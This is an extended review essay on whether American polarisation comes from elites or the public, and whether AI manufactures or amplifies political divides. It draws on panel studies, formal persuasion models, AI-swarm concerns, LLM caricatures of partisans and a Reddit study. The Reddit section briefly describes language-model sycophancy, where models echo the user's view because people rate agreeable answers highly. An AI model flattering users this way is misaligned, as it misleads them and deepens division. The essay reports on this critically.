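Errors in survey answers can also distort the results. A woman who normally leans Republican might call herself an independent in 1992 and return to her usual answer by 1996. If she also opposes abortion, it will look as though abortion moved her to the right. The corrected estimates are meant to remove this effect. In the 2006–10 panel, the correction cut the influence of issue views on party from 0.11 to 0.04, no more than the influence of party on issue views. But the correction can also go too far. A full correction of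 the 1992–96 data removed almost all of party's influence on issue views. Goren and Chapp distrusted that result because experiments have shown that party cues do alter people's moral beliefs a little, so they limited the correction. They acknowledge that they cannot prove cause with data of this kind, and say only that their theory deserves serious consideration.

The panels began in 1992, when the parties had already disagreed publicly about abortion for over a decade. They can therefore show that people acted on opinions they already held, but not how people formed those opinions. In a later book, *Moral Issues*, Goren and Chapp attribute the strength of these opinions to visceral emotions that the media have stirred up since the late 1980s. Even on their account, then, the media helped make the opinions strong enough to change someone's party.

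### The most engaged are the most divided

Alan Abramowitz has long disputed Fiorina's claim that only a small political class is polarised. In *Is Polarization a Myth?*, Abramowitz and Saunders (2008) sorted respondents to a 2004 election survey by political interest, knowledge and participation, and measured how consistently each person took liberal or conservative positions on 16 issues. In the most engaged group, 71% were consistently on one side, compared with 32% of the least engaged. The most engaged group made up 37% of respondents and almost half of voters, far more than the 15% of the country in Fiorina's political class. Within this group, 69% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans took the liberal position on gay marriage, as did 67% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans on abortion.

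In *Polarization in the American Public*, Fiorina, Abrams and Pope objected to how Abramowitz and Saunders had grouped the answers. On most questions people chose a point from 1 to 7, but Abramowitz and Saunders counted everyone from 1 to 3 as liberal and everyone from 5 to 7 as conservative. Someone who leaned slightly left on all 16 issues would therefore score the same as someone at the far left on all of them. Fiorina and colleagues looked at the original answers to six questions and found signs of movement towards both extremes between 1984 and 2004 on only one, about government help with jobs and living standards. Even there the movement was slight.

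Both sides in this debate have a point, because people can hold consistently liberal or conservative opinions without holding extreme ones. Abramowitz and Saunders showed that tens of millions of people, not only donors and activists, hold opinions that fit one political side. But their finding doesn't establish where those opinions came from, since Zaller's theory that political elites shape public opinion predicts the same pattern.

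### Do moral instincts come before politics?

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, suggests why people might divide without leaders to divide them. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong by quick intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give the five more equal weight. A liberal who thinks same-sex marriage harms nobody and treats nobody unfairly may see no objection to it, while a conservative may also consider religious authority and sexual purity. Supporters of the theory have found such differences in questionnaires and in the words that preachers use in liberal and conservative churches. If people have these intuitions before politicians appeal to them, the politicians did not create them.

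Moral differences between liberals and conservatives at a single point in time are equally consistent with politics shaping morality, since people may learn their side's politics and then adopt moral principles that justify it. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested which comes first with two panel studies and a national survey. Penn State reports that political ideology predicted moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted ideology. Political attitudes were also more stable over time than moral foundations, which weakens the case that politics rests on morality.

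Hatemi cautioned that prediction does not prove causation, and his panels have the same weaknesses as Goren and Chapp's. People may also answer questions about abstract principles less consistently than questions about politics, which would make morality look less stable than it is. Still, the two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Goren and Chapp measured opinions on two concrete issues, while Hatemi and colleagues measured general principles such as respect for authority. People may be more certain of their opinion on abortion than of the principle behind it.

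Other researchers doubt that the theory describes liberals correctly. *Social Justice and Social Order* reports two studies in which liberals and conservatives both had a morality centred on the group. The liberal version was about social justice and the conservative version about social order, and only libertarians had neither. If so, liberals and conservatives hold different values even though both care about the group.

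### Old opinions, new party lines

Sorting explains how people's opinions could be sincere and fairly stable while the partisan conflict over them is new. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) looked for sorting in answers to 47 questions from election surveys between 1972 and 2004. They reasoned that if Americans had become more ideological, a person's view on one issue should have become a better predictor of their view on another. If the parties had moved and voters had only become better at choosing the party that matched their views, opinions should have become more closely correlated with party but not much more closely correlated with each other.

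An invented example shows how the second pattern is possible. Of 80 voters, 20 are conservative on both abortion and tax, 20 are liberal on both, 20 are conservative only on abortion, and 20 are conservative only on tax. At first the parties hardly differ, and each kind of voter divides evenly between them. Then one party becomes conservative on both issues and the other liberal on both. The consistent voters all join the party that matches their views, while both kinds of mixed voter still divide evenly. Among the 40 voters in the conservative party, 30 are now conservative on abortion, compared with 10 of the 40 in the liberal party. The partisan gap on abortion has gone from 0 to 50 points, and so has the gap on tax. No voter has changed an opinion, and views on abortion are still unrelated to views on tax.

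The American data looked more like this than like a public that had become ideological. The correlation between opinion and party, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, averaged 0.17 and rose by about 0.05 a decade. Abortion was among the issues where it rose fastest. Correlations between opinions on different issues did not rise comparably. In 2004, 40% of respondents were Republicans, but only 6% were Republicans who called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

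Baldassarri and Gelman found that wealthier and more politically sophisticated voters had become more consistent in their views, which fits what Abramowitz and Saunders found among politically engaged people. Baldassarri and Gelman's data end in 2004, before most of the rise in polarisation that Young and colleagues measured. Ordinary Americans may since have become more ideologically consistent too, and Grossmann interviewed the researchers Martin Wattenberg and Austin Kozlowski about newer evidence that they have.

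Voters can also sort by changing their opinions instead of their party. In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Levendusky argued that clearer differences between party leaders had shown voters which opinions belonged with which party, and that voters more often changed their opinions to fit their party than the reverse. His earlier research, which Fiorina and colleagues describe, found that sorting had gone much further on some issues than on others. Sorting only partly reconciles the two sides, because it doesn't show how many people already held the opinions their party now represents.

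### Campaigns that look for existing disagreements

A middle position is that elites activate differences that were real but had little effect on politics. *The Persuadable Voter*, by Hillygus and Shields, focuses on voters who disagree with their own party about something that matters to them, such as a Democrat who opposes abortion or a Republican who worries about the environment. If campaigns ignore the disagreement, the voter will probably stay loyal. But the rival campaign can turn it into a wedge issue by reminding the voter of it.

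Hillygus and Shields estimated that such people made up about a quarter of voters in 2004, according to the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*. Shields says influence runs both ways, since candidates study voters' existing views to decide what to say to them. Wedge issues were almost absent from messages to the general public but more common in direct mail, which campaigns could send to the voters most likely to respond.

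The disagreements that lost the Democrats votes changed with the issues Republicans chose to raise. After Richard Nixon retreated from his early support for civil rights and came out against busing pupils to integrate schools, white Democrats who disagreed with their party about race became more likely to desert it. When Republicans later turned from race to abortion and gay rights, disagreement over moral issues became a stronger predictor of desertion.

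The effect on elections is less clear. Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million voters in 16 closely contested states switched to the other party's candidate in 2004, far more than George W. Bush's 200,000-vote margin in those states. But according to a review on Good Authority, a political science site, they did not separate Democrats who switched from Republicans who switched, so the two groups may have largely cancelled each other out. About nine in ten partisans voted for their own party's candidate, and they were no less loyal in the states where campaigning was heaviest.

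### How abortion became a party issue

Abortion is the best-documented example of activation in the United States. When the Supreme Court established a national right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, Americans disagreed about the issue, but not along party lines. Abramowitz and Saunders found an average correlation of −0.03 between opposing abortion and being a Republican for 1972 to 1980, so Democrats were, if anything, slightly more opposed. In 1976, 46% of white Americans who attended church regularly were Democrats, the same share as among those who seldom or never attended.

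The parties then took sides on abortion. In 1979 conservative organisers including Paul Weyrich helped the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell found the Moral Majority, hoping to use abortion to pull religious traditionalists away from the Democrats. The next year the Republican platform called for a constitutional amendment to protect unborn children, while the Democratic platform supported *Roe*. In a 1997 article, Greg Adams compared votes in Congress with public opinion and found that politicians divided along party lines first and the public followed gradually.

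The correlation rose to 0.08 for 1984 to 1992 and 0.18 for 1996 to 2004. Fiorina and colleagues note that it took two decades after *Roe* for most supporters of each party to agree with their party's position on abortion. By 2004 only 35% of regular white churchgoers were Democrats, compared with 51% of white people who seldom or never attended. Yet support for each of the election survey's four positions on abortion, from most to least restrictive, changed by no more than three percentage points between 1984 and 2004. The sorting was also still far from complete, as a third of strong Democrats wanted abortion to be illegal in most or all cases, and two-fifths of strong Republicans thought it should generally be legal.

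This looks like activation, but the national totals would also stay stable if some Democrats came to support abortion rights because their party did, and as many Republicans came to oppose them for the same reason. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman separated the two possibilities in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (2006), using interviews with the same people between 1992 and 1996. Among people who knew that the parties differed on abortion, those who considered the issue important tended to move towards the party that shared their view, while those who considered it less important tended to adopt their party's view.

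## The case that AI can manufacture divides

Elites have usually had to work with opinions people already held. The campaigns that Hillygus and Shields studied looked for voters who disagreed with their own party, then reminded them of the disagreement. If AI made persuasion cheap enough, elites would no longer need to find existing disagreements or be limited by public opinion. They could decide what they wanted the public to think and pay to persuade people of it.

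AI could also create a divide indirectly, by convincing people that the other side is more extreme or more united than it is. If they respond with hostility, the two sides become divided even though the impression was false.

### When elites can choose public opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) turns the first of these arguments into a mathematical model. The public is choosing between two policies, and a share *p* backs the first. The elite in power can carry out a policy only with majority support, but if the public is split exactly in half, the elite can choose either one. It gains *H* if the policy it prefers is carried out. Shifting the share by *x* costs *c(x)*, which rises faster than *x* does, so persuading 10% of the public costs more than twice as much as persuading 5%.

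In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for. If most people already agree with it, it does nothing. If most people disagree, it raises support to exactly one half, provided the cost is below *H*. Any further shift would cost more and gain nothing.

Suppose *H* is 1, 75% of people back a policy the elite opposes, and shifting opinion by *x* costs *c(x) = kx²*, so a lower *k* means cheaper persuasion. The elite has to shift opinion by 0.25. If *k* is 25, this costs 25 × 0.0625 = 1.56, more than the elite would gain, so the majority gets its policy. If *k* falls to 9, the cost is only 0.56, so it is worth it for the elite to pay for the shift, which turns a three-to-one majority into an even split.

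The price at which a shift becomes worthwhile depends heavily on how much people disagreed to begin with:

| Share against the elite at the start | Shift needed | Worth paying for if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 4 |

Even in a model where elites can buy any public opinion they like, creating a divide where none exists is their most expensive option. Splitting a public that fully agrees requires persuasion 25 times cheaper than splitting one already divided 60 to 40. As persuasion gets cheaper, elites would therefore widen minor disagreements first.

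### Why an even split is useful

Kunievsky's more surprising result is that an elite may divide the public even when most people agree with it. The elite might later want the opposite policy, and a large majority would then be hard to overturn. When the public is closely divided, persuading a small share of people is enough to create a majority for either policy.

Suppose *k* is 9 again, but the elite agrees with the 75% and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next period. If it waits, it has an even chance of paying 0.56, an expected cost of 0.28. If it reduces support to 67% now, it pays 0.06 today and 0.25 later if its aim changes, an expected total of 0.19. It therefore saves money by weakening a majority that agrees with it. At *k* = 25, the elite would do better to leave opinion alone.

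When the model has no final period, a single elite always either leaves opinion where it is or moves it closer to an even split, and it moves opinion further at each step when persuasion is cheaper. Higher stakes and greater patience strengthen this tendency. Better forecasting usually weakens it, since an elite that knows what it will want has less need to prepare for a change in its preferences.

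This can change when there are two rival elites, which Kunievsky assumes take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split is then risky for the elite in power, because the rival can overturn it just as easily. The elite in power may therefore prefer a majority so large that reversing it isn't worth the effort for the rival, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" position.

Suppose 65% of people back the policy that the first elite wants, and *k* is 25. The rival would pay for a shift of up to 20 percentage points, so it could reverse this majority. If the first elite spends 0.06 to raise support to 70%, a reversal would cost the rival everything it would gain. When persuasion is cheaper, at *k* = 9, the rival would pay for a larger shift, so the first elite has to raise support to 83%, at a cost of 0.30. If the first elite has an even chance of wanting the same policy next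 time, that chance is worth 0.5, so the spending is still worthwhile and cheaper persuasion produces a more united public in this example.

But this defence protects a country with two competitive parties only while persuasion remains fairly expensive. In the example, once *k* is below 4, even unanimous support would not deter the rival. The same pattern appears in Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, where large majorities can last when persuasion is expensive, but both elites pull the public towards an even split when it is cheap.

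### What the model assumes

The model assumes that an elite can buy any shift in opinion it can afford, that the opposition doesn't argue back until its own turn in power, and that opinion stays where it is until someone pays to move it again. It takes experiments to find out whether AI can persuade people this reliably. The cost of persuasion may not have fallen far enough either. In the example, *k* falls by almost two-thirds, while Chen and colleagues' estimates, which favoured the chatbot, put the cost of persuading a voter only a quarter to a half below that of video advertising.

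Kunievsky also measures polarisation as distance from unanimity, so it is highest when the public splits evenly. This doesn't capture how extreme people's views are or how they feel about each other. A country that splits evenly over daylight saving time but hardly cares about it counts as more polarised than one where three-quarters of the people despise the rest. The measure also ignores parties. In the earlier example of activation, the town was evenly split over school uniforms before the parties took sides, so it would have scored as fully polarised when nobody voted on the issue. Kunievsky acknowledges other definitions, including the distance between parties and dislike of the other side, and says he chose his for convenience.

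The insurance argument also fits culture-war issues poorly. It depends on elites not knowing which policy they will want, but the American parties have held opposite positions on abortion since 1980, and neither seems likely to need the other's position soon. The argument makes more sense for issues where a government might have to reverse its position, such as trade or a foreign war.

### Platforms that profit from division

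A divide can also grow without anyone intending it. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Asuman Ozdaglar, both of MIT, modelled this with James Siderius in *AI and Social Media: A Political Economy Perspective* (2025). The platforms in their model polarise voters, though they use AI to choose what people see rather than to write it.

One way AI can create divides is through recommendations. A platform that wants to keep people engaged uses AI to show them content they agree with. They see fewer opposing arguments, their views move apart, and the parties follow them. Another way is through advertising. When parties compete closely, platforms have more reason to rely on targeted adverts than on subscriptions, and these adverts polarise voters further. If one party is dominant, the platform does better by charging subscriptions, and this added polarisation disappears.

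Here voters move first and politicians follow, the reverse of most top-down accounts. The process also depends on people having political leanings for the recommendations to reinforce, so it describes amplification more than manufacture. Stiglitz and Ventur, in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling the market for news. In their model, AI can make misinformation relatively cheaper to produce and threaten the business of producers of reliable information. Without adequate regulation, the share of misinformation may rise and polarisation may intensify.

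### Simulated crowds

It may be easier to change what people think others believe than to change what they believe themselves. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people often change their opinions to match those around them, more than in response to evidence. An operator with thousands of AI accounts could exploit this by simulating a crowd. Each account would have its own history, slang and posting habits, and the accounts would like one another's posts and repeat whichever messages did best. Someone who saw the same opinion in a parents' group, a sports forum and a news thread might reasonably think it was widespread. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes a description of this danger as "the illusion that everyone agrees". The piece is from the University of British Columbia, where a member of Schroeder's team works.

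An illusion of agreement would not necessarily divide anyone. Schroeder and colleagues mostly discuss a false consensus that appears to include both parties, which might even unite people around the operator's view. To create a divide, the operator would have to show each group a different false consensus. In the town with the school uniforms, AI accounts could tell conservative parents that people like them were furious about the change, and tell liberal parents that people like them were all in favour. If both groups believed it and adopted what they took to be their side's position, the operator would have manufactured a divide on an issue nobody had thought about.

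Schroeder and colleagues warn of something close to this: "segmented realities" tailored to each community and designed to keep communities apart. They present these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Simulating a crowd would not require fully autonomous agents. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* distinguishes several levels of automation, and at one of the lower levels people still direct the accounts, which have different identities but spread a common message.

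It is less clear that a simulated crowd would change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. The researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran those accounts by hand, which limited how much they could post and how quickly they could learn from mistakes. AI removes those limits, but the accounts would still have to reach people outside a small and probably already partisan audience.

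Small experiments give the idea only modest support. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded people's positions on three topics before and after they read three peer messages on each. Opinions changed little overall, with a slight average shift towards more balanced positions. However, reading three messages is a poor substitute for months of contact with a false community. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) tested longer exposure by having people and AI agents communicate in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they thought was AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. The task was not political, and people change their wording more easily than their opinions on issues like immigration.

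Schroeder and colleagues' argument also requires many voices to be more persuasive than one voice heard equally often. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for many sources over one at equal exposure. But its participants were all AI agents, so this is weak evidence about people.

### How language models caricature partisans

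AI could also give people a false picture of the other side without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested this by telling an LLM to answer survey questions as a particular kind of voter, then comparing its answers with those of real voters.

In an early test, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the age, race, income, politics and other details of 7,530 real Americans and asked it to rate various groups as each person would, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The averages for the whole sample were close to the real ones. But when respondents were separated by party and race, ratings of the parties and of liberals and conservatives were often off by 10 to 20 points. The simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. The gap between real partisans' ratings of their own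 party and the other one was 7.8 points wider than in 2012, but ChatGPT's answers implied that it was 12.5 points wider.

The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra had shown that people also exaggerate polarisation when they guess what others think. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT exaggerated it less when the description began "I am" instead of "You are", although its answers were less accurate overall. ChatGPT may have learned from human writing to caricature other people.

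Later models still stereotype voters by party. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 LLMs and found that they relied heavily on a voter's party to guess the voter's opinions on every issue studied. Their guesses were much less accurate for people who fit the stereotype less well, such as Black Republicans. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) found a similar error in how some models simulated people's social circles. The models overestimated how much contact Democrats had with other Democrats and underestimated how much Republicans had with Democrats. Larger models made much the same mistakes.

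Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used three American surveys to measure how much newer models exaggerate partisan differences. The simulated partisan gap was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people, and views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. Baldassarri and Gelman had found that most Americans' opinions on different issues are only loosely related, so the models made the public look more ideological than it is.

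OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most extreme results, but the comparison is not quite fair because it answered all of a voter's questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency, and the researchers tested it on only one survey. Telling models that real people often hold mixed views weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated voter answer more randomly. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated voter its own values, level of interest in politics, and specific disagreements with its party, although the answers still differed from real people's.

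These studies tested survey answers, but most political content takes other forms. A caricature matters most when an AI account poses as an ordinary partisan, because readers may take its unusually consistent opinions as typical of the other party. Asking a chatbot what Republicans think may be less misleading. Bang and colleagues cite research in which LLMs were better at describing the range of opinion in a group than at imitating its members.

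### How false beliefs could become real hostility

A caricature of the other party might produce a real divide. Someone reads extreme posts from supposed opponents and concludes that most of the other party thinks that way. They come to dislike its supporters, avoid talking to them, and prefer politicians who promise to fight them. People in the other party notice the hostility and become hostile in return. Both sides then have a real reason to dislike each other, even though the original belief was false.

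Levendusky and Malhotra tested part of this in experiments with news coverage, published in 2016. People who read that Americans were deeply polarised came to think the country was more divided, and disliked the other party's supporters more. But they moderated their own positions on issues. A false picture of a divided country could therefore increase affective polarisation while slightly reducing position polarisation.

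More recent experiments have tried to reverse the process. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans what the other party's supporters thought about buying environmentally friendly products. Democrats thought the average Republican was opposed, but the average Republican was moderately in favour. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much closer. Each participant then spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. Afterwards, their guesses were more accurate, and their warmth towards the other party had risen by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, with the largest increases among those whose guesses had improved most.

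That link could mean that correcting false beliefs reduces hostility, or that people who liked the chatbot were more willing to believe it. In a second experiment, Democrats talked to a Republican chatbot, chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders. The first group gave Republicans an average rating of 29, against 17 in both other groups. Talking to a friendly AI was not enough to raise ratings, so the chatbot's Republican identity or what it said must have mattered. A pleasant conversation with a supposed Republican might have helped even if it taught people nothing, but the researchers' analysis of the conversations suggested that information mattered more than friendliness.

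The chatbots were themselves caricatures. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more concern for the environment, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.1. It still improved Democrats' guesses, because they had started even further from the truth. An exaggerated AI portrayal can therefore reduce misperception among people whose own view of the other side is less accurate. It is more likely to do harm where people know little about the other side's views or already judge them fairly accurately, as they might on a new issue.

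In another experiment with Democrats, talking to the chatbot raised warmth by nearly half a standard deviation immediately after the conversation, but a week later the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If hostility that comes from false beliefs fades as quickly, a single misleading video would do little lasting damage, and the danger would come from seeing such content constantly.

The long-term trend in the United States is another reason for doubt. In Lelkes's data, which end in 2012, hostility rose but perceptions of polarisation did not become less accurate. Growing misperception therefore can't explain the rise, although existing misperceptions may have contributed to it.

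## The case that AI amplifies divides that already exist

A false crowd or a caricature of the other party can create a divide only if people see it and believe it. Those who expect AI mainly to amplify existing divides doubt that this will happen often. People have limited time, and they tend to spend it on sources they trust and content that fits what they already think, a habit researchers call *selective exposure*. Someone who reads fifty posts a day will still read about fifty if AI makes posts ten times as plentiful, and will probably choose ones they agree with. Most of the extra content about abortion or immigration would then reach people who had already taken a side, and at most make them surer of it.

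Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They review research on whether AI changes election results, not whether it divides people, so some of their evidence applies to culture wars only indirectly.

### Why more content may change little

Simon and Altay's first reason is that mass persuasion is difficult, whoever writes the messages. They cite Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later trial, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

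An average effect of zero could hide a growing divide if a message moved the two sides in opposite directions. In one experiment that Simon and Altay describe, repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. But other researchers tested for polarisation directly, by removing political adverts from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no effect.

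The second reason is that demand matters more than supply. People who dislike vaccines are much more likely than others to visit websites that criticise vaccines, and exposure to false and inflammatory content is concentrated in a small group who seek it out. The internet already has more such content than this group can read. Simon and Altay make an exception for subjects on which little information is available, where AI content could have a stronger effect. A new issue is more likely than abortion to be such a subject.

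More realistic fakes may not persuade many more people either. People accept a story largely because it supports their side or comes from a source they trust, so a crude fake often works as well. Politicians can also mislead people without fakes. Simon and Altay note that far-right politicians use true, emotional stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general.

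It is also unclear whether tailoring AI-written messages to each voter makes them much more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailored ones were not measurably more persuasive than generic ones. Campaigns also have to pay to deliver the messages. Chen and colleagues' cost estimates favoured chatbots, but they still concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand.

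Finally, according to research that Simon and Altay cite, voters stop following their party's cues when its position conflicts too strongly with their interests or existing views. This would make it hard to create a divide just by announcing where each party stands, except on issues where people have no interests or views at stake.

### The 2024 elections

Many commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay collected counts of how much of the misleading or viral content that year involved AI:

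| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

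In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. In the United States, Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams kept to routine uses of AI, such as drafting emails and social media posts.

Slovakia is the best-known apparent exception. Two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the result and the recording's popularity. If so, the recording amplified an existing divide, though nobody can observe how the election would have gone without it.

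These counts are weaker evidence about culture wars than about deception. Fact-checkers look for false claims, so they would not count an AI-written comment that expressed an opinion, or an openly labelled AI video that mocked the other side. Simon and Altay say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

### Does the argument still hold in 2026?

The evidence also comes from a time when people used AI much less. In 2025, only about 7% of people in an international survey used it to get news. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to find and create election information. Sponsors also spent heavily on AI-generated adverts that year. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, had already warned that the absence of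 a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

Experiments have since weakened the claim that political persuasion barely works. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

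*AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots did more to persuade a candidate's opponents than to mobilise supporters, and people who listened to the other side's case moved towards it.

Simon and Altay had already accepted that conversations with language models can change people's opinions. In a later article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still expects AI to have little effect on elections. His main reply is that researchers in a large British study paid people to talk to the chatbots, whereas outside an experiment people can ignore a chatbot or dismiss it as biased, as they already do with news outlets they dislike. Velez and colleagues' experiment supports his point that people can ignore a chatbot, since many users never came across the chatbot's hidden arguments. The case for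 amplification therefore now depends more on people rarely choosing to hear from the other side than on their being hard to persuade.

### A natural experiment on Reddit

People who seek agreement can also get it directly from AI. Language models tend to agree with the view presented to them, which is called sycophancy, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people rate agreeable answers highly. Someone who asks a model to write a reply to a political post may therefore get one that endorses the post.

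In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues looked for signs of this in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, covering September 2022 through February 2023 and the same months a year earlier. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the later period. They subtracted the change after 30 November 2021 from the change after 30 November 2022 to try to remove seasonal shifts and isolate ChatGPT's effect.

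The researchers measured political slant using speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record. Phrases that Democrats used more often, such as "gun violence", pulled a comment's score towards −1, while phrases that Republicans used more often, such as "illegal immigrants", pulled it towards +1. The researchers classed each person as liberal, neutral or conservative by the average score of that person's comments from June to the start of December 2021.

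On this measure, liberals' comments became 0.003 more liberal after ChatGPT's release, relative to the previous year, and conservatives' comments became more conservative by the same amount. The shift is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of comment scores. But because most comments score at or near zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that it would be enough to move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30% of their side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly over the same period. If ChatGPT caused both changes, it made the forum more politically divided but also more polite.

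Wang and colleagues think echoing caused the polarisation. They found that replies that a detector flagged as AI-assisted shifted towards the slant of the messages they answered. Liberals sounded more liberal when replying to other liberals and a little more conservative when replying to conservatives. The first effect was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more polarised.

The shift was about four times as large among less active users (everyone outside the busiest 10%). Their comments also became longer and more predictable than in the previous year, both signs of AI writing. Wang and colleagues infer that people who seldom comment were more likely to let ChatGPT write for them. Hostility fell more among active users, and it fell even in comments the detector classified as human-written, which the researchers attribute to polite AI comments changing the tone of the forum.

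### Did the two sides really move apart?

Other political events in late 2022 could also have moved the two sides apart. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* that June, the midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and a congressional committee recommended prosecuting Trump three weeks after it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with three false release dates: one year earlier, six months earlier, and the day of the midterms. They did not find the two sides moving apart in any of these tests, and concluded that neither the election nor a longer trend was responsible.

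Their own estimates suggest another explanation. Adding up the figures gives the change in each year separately, where a minus sign means comments became more liberal:

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference, attributed to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liberals | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| All conservatives | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Less active liberals | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
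| Less active conservatives | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Neither side moved much after ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the effect comes from the year before, when both sides moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers sorted people would produce this pattern even if AI had no effect. Suppose someone posted three comments in autumn 2021, and one mentioned "gas prices", a phrase that Republicans used more. That one comment classifies them as conservative. It also raises their score for the months before 30 November 2021, because the sorting period includes those months. Their next few comments are about something else and score zero, so they appear to have moved to the centre. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. This shift would not recur a year later, because the sorting had ended long before, so subtracting one year's change from the other's makes the sides appear to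 have moved apart in 2022.

This would also explain why the shift was largest among less active users. When someone has posted only a few comments, a single phrase can decide how they are classed, so their later comments are more likely to look different. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the shift began immediately after ChatGPT's release. That is surprisingly fast for people to adopt a new product, but it matches the end of the sorting period on 1 December.

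The results from the false release dates fit the same explanation. Moving the date back a year nearly reversed the main result, with liberals appearing to move 0.0033 to the right and conservatives 0.0030 to the left, as we would expect if 2021 was the unusual year. Moving it back six months compares 2022 with the end of May 2021, just before the sorting period began, and both sides' comments became more partisan at exactly that point. The midterm test can't reveal the problem, because its comparison months all fall within the sorting period.

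The evidence that less active users adopted ChatGPT has the same weakness. After ChatGPT's release, the average length of these users' comments changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the detector rated the comments slightly more human than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence, but still attribute it to ChatGPT.

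Hostility fell after the release, but only by about 3% of a standard deviation. The end of the midterm campaign may explain the fall more than the release does, since the tests with false dates covered political slant but not hostility. The fall was also larger among active users, who showed fewer signs of using AI.

Both of the study's main measures are also rough. A liberal who attacks "voter ID laws" would score as more conservative because the phrase is a Republican one. Wang and colleagues compared their slant scores with seven other automated measures, and none explained even 0.1% of the variation. The detector gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human, although three-quarters of the period came before ChatGPT existed.

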